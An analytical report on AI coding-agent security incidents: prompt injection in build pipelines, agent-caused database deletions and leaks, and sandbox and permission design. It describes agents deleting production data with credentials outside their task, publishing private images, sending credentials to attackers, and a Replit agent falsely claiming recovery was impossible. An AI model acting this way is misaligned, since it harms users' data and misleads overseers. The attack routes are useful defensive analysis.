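Projects other than Cline also let any GitHub user start their agents. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found the same setting in an Anthropic example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. Anthropic's documentation called the setting a significant security risk but listed issue labelling as an acceptable use.

RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the problem on 17 January, a month before the unauthorised Cline release. Between February and April, Anthropic made several rounds of fixes while RyotaK kept finding ways around them.

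Another flaw, which did not depend on that setting, was in Anthropic's GitHub action. The action was supposed to start only for people who could change the repository, but in one mode it also accepted any automated account. The action's own repository used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action's code and reached every project that depended on it. Anthropic fixed the permission check within four days.

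Anthropic paid $4,800 for RyotaK's findings, which it scored at 7.8, and $100 for Guan's flaw, which it scored at 9.4. This is possibly because Anthropic had promised that its permission check would keep outsiders away but had never said the security reviewer could resist prompt injection. If so, researchers can't learn much from the payments about how much damage a flaw could do.

Microsoft found a further gap in Anthropic's action and reported it on 29 April. The action removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool worked inside the main program, where the API key was still available. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May. Guan had got past Copilot's filter through a similar gap.

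RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, and advises against letting strangers start these workflows at all.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated the same class of flaw in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged had stolen pipeline secrets from the makers' own repositories, where the agents ran in their default configurations. The companies that built the agents had set up these workflows themselves, so it is hard to blame careless users.

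eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that all three companies released mitigations. Anthropic issued several patches and, unlike in April, a CVE number. Other organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described an attack on OpenAI much like the one Khan had described at Cline. Codex was labelling new issues in its own public repository. The researchers started with the text of an issue, escaped the agent's sandbox and used the pipeline's cache to gain control of the process that publishes Codex on npm. Developers download that package millions of times a month, and a real attacker could have put malicious code in its next release.

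Worty and Madder work for Depi, a company that sells a tool for finding such weaknesses. The tool had flagged the Codex workflow, but Depi's customers thought the warning was a false alarm because they could not believe Codex was vulnerable.

### Separating the agent from the credential

Most of these fixes blocked one route to a secret and left the secret in the same job as the agent. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents in GitHub's pipelines, instead keeps secrets out of the agent's job. It works in five steps:

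1. The project declares what the agent may read and which actions it may request, such as adding a comment. GitHub's software turns this into a workflow with fixed permissions and network rules.
2. The agent starts in a temporary sandbox with read-only access and no secrets. It still has to reach its model, but a proxy outside the sandbox can add the model key to its requests.
3. The agent reads the issue and does its work. If it wants to post something, it submits a structured request, which the system holds until the agent has finished.
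4. The system removes any secrets from the output, checks it for signs of an attack and cleans up the text.
5. A separate job, which has permission to write to the repository, carries out the requests that the project allows.

InfoQ (2026) explains that a misled agent on a shared runner could read secrets from environment variables and configuration files. Under this design, an attacker can still mislead the agent, but the agent has no credentials to reveal. GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent cannot change the repository directly.

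The check between the jobs works best when the permitted action is simple. Ordinary software can easily compare a requested label with a list of allowed labels, but private information in a comment or malicious code in a change is harder for it to detect.

According to GitHub, this arrangement requires one extra job. It is also less flexible, because a project has to decide in advance what its agent may do, and the agent can't post something, look at the result and correct it in the same run.

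Separate jobs are also not enough if they share files. Cline kept its triage agent and its publishing credentials in different workflows, but both workflows used the same cache. A project that adopts GitHub's layout should therefore keep the job with the credential from loading anything the agent's job could have changed.

A misled agent can do some harm even without access to secrets. GitHub mentions an agent that floods maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, or adds objectionable links. Limiting how many times an agent can take each action reduces the flooding.

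The agent could also propose harmful code. Microsoft describes an attempt in a copy of a large documentation project, where the attacker disguised instructions to the agent as a feature request. The agent added hidden content to a page, and that content would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged and published the change. A human reviewer might have caught it, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that projects can configure some changes to merge automatically.

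Read-only access can also be dangerous. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes Noma Security's test of a workflow built on GitHub's system. The agent answered issues in a public repository but could also read the organisation's private repositories. Levi opened an innocent-looking issue, and the agent posted text from a private repository in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a reworded request got past them.

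The project had allowed the agent both to read the private files and to post the comment, so the agent did not need a stolen credential. The workflow therefore failed Microsoft's test even with the write credential in a separate job. An agent that answers strangers in a public repository should be able to read only that repository. If an organisation wants an agent to search its private code, it can let only its own staff start the agent, and it can have the agent post its answers somewhere private.

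## Deleted databases and leaked passwords without an attacker

Agents have also destroyed or exposed data during ordinary work for their own users, without being misled by an outsider as the agents in build pipelines were. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database, and in April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the data of a company called PocketOS. Both companies' customers eventually got their data back. A report from November 2026 describes a third case, in which an assistant read far more than it needed and exposed live passwords, a leak that restoring a backup can't undo.

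### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit is a browser-based service where people build and host apps with the help of an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was using it in July 2025. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he spent nine days working with the agent on a front end for a database of business contacts. Replit hosted both the app and the database, and the agent could change either.

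Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, and returned to find the database erased. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent evidently still had access to the database during the freeze.

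The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent. But The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried a rollback despite the agent's advice and recovered the data, according to the software engineer Vanlightly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one a live app uses. SFist (2025) reports that Masad called this "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback.

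### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway does not name the customer, but it reproduces the same request to delete the same piece of storage, and the two accounts agree on the main events.

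On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway that held the production database. It did this with a Railway token it had found on the machine.

Crane adds that the token was in a file unrelated to the task and that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses. Railway confirms that the token was on the user's machine and gave access to the whole account.

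The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

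More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, and Leib (2026) reported on 30 April in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway considered the data restored. Crane's three-month gap was therefore temporary, but the deletion still disrupted the rental companies.

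Railway says it keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. It does not say which copy it used.

### The assistant that could not find a file

Much less is established about the November case. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it later reported that it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens.

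The source is probably NordLayer, a security company, because TechRadar tags the article with NordLayer and its product AI Scout. The same writer had covered AI Scout in October, in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*. The product monitors browsers, desktop apps and coding agents, and can block a prompt that contains a credential (Foroudian, 2026, *AI Scout*). If AI Scout supplied the data, the evidence would come from monitored work computers, which is better than relying only on an agent's own account, but also from a company that sells protection against this kind of leak. NordLayer's data does not appear to be public, and it is unclear how long the leak went unnoticed or whether anyone replaced the passwords.

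It is also unclear where the passwords went. Docker describes how an agent that opens a configuration file to find a key's name also reads its value, and may then copy that value into a test or a commit. Even if it doesn't, the value has been sent to the model provider and recorded in the transcript. A company that monitors prompts might reasonably call that a leak, but it is far less serious than posting a password publicly.

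Heaton (2026) reports in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the security company Glow found over 13,000 internal images that agents had made public on GitHub. The images belonged to developers at some 300 organisations and showed material such as customer billing records and an internal payments console. Developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a pull request, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures and linked to them.

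About 93 per cent of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would have missed them. Scanners that look for secrets in text would not have found them either.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of what caused the damage. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Cursor's agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

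When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model generates an answer from the text in its context window, which includes the user's rules, the agent's commands and their results, and the user's question. The context does not include a record of the computation that produced the earlier choice. The model can therefore compare the rules with the deletion and accurately list the violations without access to what led it to request the deletion. The user's question may also suggest an answer, particularly if it already blames the agent.

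Replit's agent was unreliable after the deletion, because it wrongly said that recovery was impossible. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also records reports that the agent had fabricated test results and data. Nobody can check whether "panicked" describes anything that happened inside the model. Masad's statement is more useful, because it shows that an agent in development could reach the production database.

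In the PocketOS case, the request shows which volume the agent deleted and which token it used, but not what the agent expected to happen. Railway writes that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step, but its servers would have received only the request, so this explanation probably comes from Crane's post and should not count as separate confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because the chatbot supplied some of the details.

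The agent may well have guessed, as it said. Text it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than its later explanation, especially if it had described the volume as belonging to staging. But even that text would not be conclusive. In the Bochum experiment on memory files, an agent rejected the harmful advice in its reasoning and then wrote insecure code anyway.

Glow investigated the cause by repeating the task in a laboratory, where an agent again created a public repository and explained that reviewers could not otherwise see the images. This explanation is more credible than the two confessions because the gap in GitHub's program was real and agents at many organisations had responded to it the same way.

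### What would have limited the damage

Each case had a different weak point, so no single safeguard would have been enough for all three:

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | November 2026 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credential | Access to a test database only would have protected the live data | A token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted storage | Keys with narrow scopes would have been less useful to anyone who obtained them |
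| Separate test and production systems | Replit added this afterwards | PocketOS had this, but the token worked in both | Test passwords would have exposed little |
| Delay before deletion | The rollback had a similar effect | Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay, but its programming interface did not | No help |
| Backups the same credential cannot erase | An earlier checkpoint survived | Railway kept offsite copies | No help |

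Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root" and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Railway says it already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

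Railway mostly limits where a token works, but Crane also wants limits on what it can do. If the web addresses belonged to the production system, a token restricted to production could probably still have deleted the production volume, while one restricted to staging would have kept that volume safe but could not have changed the addresses. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

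Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. If these delays had been in place, Crane could have undone the mistake on Friday afternoon. But a delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and a business that closed on Friday and reopened on Monday could miss the whole 48 hours. The delay also has to be outside the agent's control, or an agent trying to free up storage might cancel it.

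An independent backup protects against a deletion that nobody notices until later. Crane argues that a copy stored in the same volume as the original should not be called a backup. This is right for accidental deletion, since one request can remove both. A customer in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum responded to the incident by adding another safeguard to the standard backups. The age of a backup also matters. PocketOS had a copy that survived the deletion, but it was missing three months of bookings.

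*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, says that damage by agents is usually irreversible because agents act at machine speed. Speed explains why nobody intervened during the nine-second deletion, but recovery depended on the copies Railway kept. Cyera counted 27 reported incidents from January to November 2025 and a jump starting that December, which it links to companies' adoption of autonomous coding tools. The count is not a rate per user or session, and growing press interest may account for some of the increase.

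The two famous recoveries may also be unrepresentative, since less prominent customers may get less help. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, and both companies' chief executives became involved. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported on Railway's forum that the company's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. The user later marked the post as solved without saying whether the data was recovered. This is one customer's unverified report, but it conflicts with Railway's claim that the agent submits every destructive operation for review first.

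Neither delays nor backups would have helped with the November leak, because only replacing the passwords makes the leaked copies useless.

### An instruction and a missing ability

Lemkin had told Replit's agent to make no changes and, according to SFist, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Crane's project had safety rules in addition to those Cursor gives its agent. Both agents still had the access needed to break these rules.

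A model treats an instruction as one piece of text among many, and the instruction may conflict with the goal of finishing the task. The model also has to recognise when an instruction applies, because rule writers cannot list every harmful action in advance. In its confession, Cursor's agent quoted one rule that banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent said that deleting a volume was worse. That is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but the rule did not mention storage or databases.

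A coding agent can break even a simple, specific rule. Roleke ran a small test in which agents had to add a feature to a project without opening its configuration files. The agents read the files anyway, apparently losing track of the instruction partway through. Roleke sells a related product, and a few trials cannot establish how often this happens.

If a token lacks permission to delete storage, the service refuses the request whatever the model has concluded. Ordinary software checks the permission each time, so a long conversation or a confused plan doesn't change the result. System prompts, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, are by contrast "advisory, not enforcing", as Crane puts it.

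However, removing one ability is not enough if another route remains open. The agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem and found a different credential. The assistant in the November report could not find one file and read everything else. The agents in Glow's investigation could not attach a picture, so they published it. In each case, the agent caused harm by working around an obstacle. A developer therefore has to consider every credential the session can reach, including those left over from other work.

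Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and keeps none on disk. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse any of those tools, so Railway's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

Crane proposes that deletions also require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message or email. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion unless someone approved it by mistake, which could well happen because users readily accept permission prompts.

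### Who is responsible

Responsibility was fairly easy to assign in the Replit case because one company made the agent and hosted the database. Masad accepted that the deletion should not have been possible, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports an apology. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* also warns that people who build software mainly by instructing an AI may misunderstand what agents can do. But Lemkin asked how anyone could use Replit for a live product "if it ignores all orders".

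PocketOS was using Cursor's agent and a database hosted by Railway. Crane blames Cursor for advertising protection against destructive actions when that protection did not work. Crane's post also cites a December 2025 case in which an agent ran commands despite an instruction to run nothing, and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug. Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they affected every customer with production data on Railway. The post leaves the responsibility of Anthropic, which made the model, for another time.

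Railway replies that its programming interface treated the request like any other made with a valid token. Automated scripts depend on that behaviour, and the interface could not detect that an agent had misunderstood its task. But Railway also changed the interface and promised to make token permissions clearer, which Tom's Hardware interprets as accepting some of the blame.

The Daily WTF, a website about software mistakes, criticises Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and Crane for storing one in a file. A customer on Railway's forum thought that people who did not leave a production key in a random file "should be fine".

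Crane could have kept the token away from the agent and stored a recent backup with another company. But critics go too far if they treat the stored token as the whole cause. Developers' machines commonly contain such files, and Crane believed this token could only manage web addresses. Railway has admitted that its own process made the mistake easy.

Railway seems to me most responsible for how much damage one request could do. It already knew that customers sometimes delete things by accident, because it gave dashboard users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Neither Crane nor Cursor could have added that delay to Railway's API. Cursor is more responsible for what happened before the request, since its agent searched for a credential outside the task and used it without asking, which Railway could not have detected from a valid token.

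## File and network limits in Claude Code and Claude Cowork

A permission prompt might have prevented the PocketOS deletion if someone had read it carefully, and a sandbox might have kept the forgotten token out of the agent's reach. In May 2026, Anthropic published an account that describes how it uses both protections in its own products and reports several failures. It advises restricting what an agent can reach before trying to influence what the agent chooses to do.

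### Prompts, the sandbox and the automatic reviewer

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of these prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the approved actions were risky.

Users' attention to the prompts began to slip within weeks of the launch. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, which suggests that they watch the overall direction rather than each step. That only works if the user can tell when the agent is going wrong, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

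Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84 per cent in use inside the company, because commands inside it can run without separate approval. This figure measures interruptions, not accidents or attacks, and it can't be combined with the approval rate. If the sandbox reduces 100 prompts to 16, the seven requests that users would have refused may be among those 16 or among the 84 that now run without a prompt.

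In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks about 83 per cent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. The 83 per cent figure doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, and neither rate shows how common overeager actions are. If 10 of 10,000 actions were overeager, for example, the classifier would block about eight of them and miss two, and it would also block about 40 harmless ones.

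According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the reviewer is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. When Anthropic announced the change, it was still optional for Enterprise customers and API users. The 93 per cent approval rate therefore describes an arrangement that many users no longer have.

Willison was unconvinced by auto mode in March 2026 because a protection that relies on AI can give different results each time. He preferred a sandbox whose limits on files and connections always apply. Auto mode's default rules also let the agent install the packages a Python project lists, so the agent could still install a malicious new version of one.

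Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. But its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

### What each design can reach

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of its main agent products, partly based on how well it expects users to judge what the agent is doing.

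The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and discards it after each session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps its customers apart from one another. The drawback is that the user has no workspace that lasts between sessions.

Claude Code runs on the user's machine, and Anthropic assumes most Claude Code users are developers who can read a command. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to limit each shell command and any program the command starts.

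The typical Claude Cowork user can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user selects.

| | Container (claude.ai) | Command sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Cowork on the desktop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Temporary files for that session | Reads most of the computer; writes to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The folders the user connects, a scratch area and some read-only reference material |
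| Credentials | None from the user's computer | Any that the user's account can read, unless the user blocks them | A limited token for the session; the user's own logins stay outside |
| Network | Set by the organisation; none by default for Enterprise customers | No address until the user or the automatic reviewer approves it | Set by the organisation; none by default for Enterprise customers |
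| Parts of the harness outside the boundary | The chat service, on Anthropic's servers | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers and helper programs | The agent loop, file tools, web fetching and local MCP servers |

Claude Code's file and network limits apply only after the user turns on the sandbox, which is off by default. Without it, the only barrier at the edge of the project folder is a permission prompt, and Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user can. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has configured it to stop.

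A command that fails inside the sandbox may also run again outside it. In manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt first. However, a saved permission for the command also covers the second run, so an approval from months earlier can let the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off, but until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn them back on.

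The hooks and local MCP servers outside the sandbox have the user's full access. This is a significant gap because hooks played a part in the folder trust flaws. To isolate them too, a user has to run Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which is still a research preview. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

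Cowork's first version also ran the agent loop, the part of the harness that passes requests between the model and its tools, inside the virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the loop outside this boundary, onto the user's computer. It also moved out the local MCP servers, some of which have to work with databases or other programs on that computer.

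Anthropic considers moving the loop to have minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. But it no longer confines the agent's file tools, so ordinary application software has to keep them within the selected folders. Anthropic reviewed its failures and found that standard components such as virtual machines had held up, but the custom software it had written around them had failed. Moving the loop made file access depend more on this custom software.

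Users can connect a folder to Cowork as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. With the last setting, the agent can presumably still overwrite a file's contents. Isolation also has a drawback for companies, because their monitoring software can't detect activity inside the virtual machine.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default, and local sessions remain only for existing desktop deployments. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026 still run locally. In the cloud, the agent loop and the code it runs share a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure.

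A cloud session can still reach files on the user's computer, but only through the desktop app and only in connected folders. Anthropic's servers then process the contents of any file the session opens. The session can't reach addresses on a company's private network. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can if the company connects it to the network through Tailscale, software for linking machines securely. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Tailscale's warning that Codex could by default reach "nearly everything" on such a network. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity and rules so that it doesn't inherit the access of the person who set it up.

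### Why file limits need network limits

If a sandbox limits file access but leaves the network open, an agent misled by a bug report can send anything it can read to any address. In Claude Code, this could include many files outside the project, because the sandbox's default file limits mainly restrict writing. A user can also block reading outside the project, but the attacker may want the project's own code.

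If the sandbox limits the network but not files, a misled agent can't send anything directly to an unapproved address, but it can alter a file that another program will run later, such as the terminal's start-up file. That file then runs outside the sandbox, with the user's ordinary network connection. The agent could also rewrite its own settings to give itself more access in the next session.

Since version 2.1.216, Claude Code has let users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits, for cases where they want to control where commands connect but not what they write. Anthropic advises doing this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access. A project's settings cannot turn off the file limits. An administrator can also lock the list of approved addresses, but this reduces the risk without removing it, because the list applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

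Even with both limits on, a user has to know which tools each rule covers. A sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool, and the sandbox's list of approved addresses doesn't limit Claude's web-fetching tool. A permission rule against reading the file is better because it stops the file-reading tool and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox.

Settings files are a risk even when the whole harness runs in Anthropic's separate sandbox program. The program blocks some dangerous changes by default, but users have to give the agent write access to Claude Code's configuration folder for it to work. Unless they protect the settings in that folder, a session can add a hook that runs the next time they start Claude Code without the sandbox. Anthropic recommends checking every writable location after an unattended run.

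### A harmful instruction from the user

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. It included a Claude Code prompt that, among routine steps, told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the data 24 times.

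The result shows how consistently Claude followed one particular prompt. The exercise as described involved one person, so it doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails.

Unlike in the build pipeline attacks, the instructions came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. Anthropic says its classifiers had nothing to catch because they look for departures from what the user wants. Anthropic also says a human contractor would have done the same, though some contractors would surely have asked why the client's passwords had to go to an outside address.

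Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing data. Claude Code's current defaults would not reliably do either. The sandbox is off by default, and even with it on, commands can read credentials unless the user has blocked that access. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before connecting to an unfamiliar address, but the request would go to the employee who had just trusted the email.

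Anthropic lets administrators block every address outside a central list instead of leaving the decision to the user. The block covers only traffic that goes through the sandbox, so a company also has to restrict the agent's web tools or run the whole harness in an isolated environment.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Then someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The researchers added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Any company that keeps attack text in incident records its agents can search has the same problem.

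### Data that left through an approved address

In the other failure, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, Cowork's limits worked as designed and the data still got out. An attacker had hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account in a file in the user's workspace. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because its destination was Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work.

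Anthropic used to treat its list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations. It now treats each approval as permission to use every function at that address. For example, its API can answer Claude's requests but can also store files for anyone with an account. An administrator who approves a site therefore has to consider who else can receive data there. Thieves in the Nx attack and researchers testing Copilot both moved data out through GitHub.

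Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that examines requests to the Anthropic API. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks options that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data for the agent.

The proxy is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. This position may make the proxy easier to defeat. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms lie outside the virtual machine's operating system and would survive an agent taking full control of it, so a proxy inside would presumably be at risk.

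The fix also covers only Anthropic's API. An approved site that accepts uploads from many accounts needs a similar check, and the operator of the sandbox may not be able to build one. In May 2026, Claude Code's standard proxy allowed or blocked connections by host name and did not examine their encrypted contents. Anthropic warned that approving a broad site such as GitHub could let data out, and suggested that organisations with stricter needs install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Such a proxy can apply finer rules, but it gives whoever runs it access to everything the agent sends.

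### GitHub and Adversa AI on a hostile web page

Companies disagree about who is responsible when nothing stops data from leaving. In October 2026, Adversa AI reported that GitHub Copilot's command-line program could leak a developer's secrets after the developer asked it to read a single web page. Copilot was in autopilot mode, which does not stop to ask for approval. According to Heaton, the contents of a file for production passwords and keys reached the test attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on screen showed that a file had left.

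GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It told The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. The user had also chosen to work without the prompts that GitHub describes in its documentation as "a key safety mechanism" for agents that run locally.

Developers read unfamiliar web pages all day, and an agent that can't do so safely is much less useful. They also can't check a page for hidden instructions before opening it. The user here supplied only an address, whereas the user in Anthropic's exercise gave the agent the harmful prompt itself.

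The results also depended on the model. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Adversa AI says that if Copilot chooses the model automatically, the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one is running. This weakens GitHub's argument, because a user may accept the risk of reading a strange page but cannot sensibly accept a risk that changes with the model Copilot chooses without telling them.

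Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy, recommends choosing a model instead of leaving the setting on automatic. That would make the agent more predictable, but a refusal in one test gives only limited reassurance. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a standard test of prompt injection. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, the rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

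Heaton also advises developers to keep production secrets off their machines and to leave the prompts on when an agent reads material they did not write. These measures depend less on the model. An enforced list of approved addresses would also have blocked the leak in Adversa AI's test, provided the attacker's server was not on the list.

### Files that only the compiler may read

A file limit is harder to set when the agent's work depends on the file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this problem at the University of Iowa, where Claude Code works on a fluid flow simulator. Such programs often include a research group's unpublished models of materials and chemical reactions, or licensed models that the group may not share. The compiler has to read the files containing these models, but if the agent reads them, their contents enter a transcript that leaves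 the machine.

The available controls can't express this rule because the agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account. A container that hides the files from the agent also hides them from the compiler. Permission rules check command wording and file paths, and the sandbox checks only paths. None of these controls can distinguish which program is reading a file. The project's instruction file can state the rule but doesn't enforce it.

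Roy listed 15 ways in which a protected file's contents could reach the agent. Permission rules and the sandbox both blocked two. The sandbox alone blocked another seven, and permission rules alone blocked one. Neither blocked the remaining five, which use programs that the rules already allow, such as the compiler. Roy had seen two of the 15 routes refused in practice, using decoy files, and classified the other 13 by reasoning from the documentation and the rules.

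A list of forbidden commands also proved hard to maintain. In five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision extended the blocks on 15 commands from one protected location to the other and added no new commands. The rules could be clumsy in daily use too. Over seven weeks, the harness refused 64 requests, and in 54 of them it rejected a whole chain of commands because of one part. Only four refusals were classed as protecting the restricted files.

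To let the program build without giving the agent the files, Roy suggests a broker, a separate service that the agent can ask for a build:

1. The protected files belong to a second user account, outside the folders the agent can see.
2. The agent names the version of its own code that it wants built, and cannot add anything else to the request.
3. The second account builds the program, following instructions that the agent cannot edit.
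4. A filter removes protected material from the reply before the agent receives it.

The filter is the difficult part because compilers often quote the faulty line in an error message, and that line may come from a protected file. Returning only "passed" or "failed" leaks much less, but the agent then cannot use the messages to correct its work, which is the main reason to have an agent there. A person also has to maintain the build instructions. Roy considers the broker a good choice when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits, and a poor one when they are still under development.

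For stronger protection, an administrator who controls the whole machine can label files and programs in Linux so that the operating system lets the compiler open a file but stops the agent from opening it. The agent can still read the compiler's output, and even the finished program contains the numerical constants from the protected models.

Other products have similar gaps. According to GitHub documentation quoted by Roy, GitHub's feature for excluding files doesn't work in Copilot's command-line program or in its agent mode in code editors. Cursor warns that its agent can still reach ignored files through the terminal or MCP tools.

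In the Iowa setup, the agent can still see compiler error messages, and Roy accepts that these may reveal some protected lines. A group whose licence forbids any disclosure would also need to stop the agent from reading the build output.

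## Cloud sessions that use credentials they cannot read

Roy's build broker would let an agent use protected files without reading them. Some cloud services do the same with credentials. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex shows why that is worth the effort. In December 2025, Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, told OpenAI that an attacker could steal a GitHub token from inside a Codex cloud session. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by February 2026.

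### The token inside a Codex session

Codex's cloud service runs each task in a container, which must first fetch the repository. The container used a short-lived GitHub token to do this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). OpenAI removes user-configured secrets before the agent starts, but the container still had to hold this token temporarily to reach GitHub.

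SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that researchers at Phantom Labs could obtain tokens tied to repositories, workflows and private code. The tokens were too short-lived to use the next day, so Phantom Labs automated the attack. It could reach several people who worked on the same repository.

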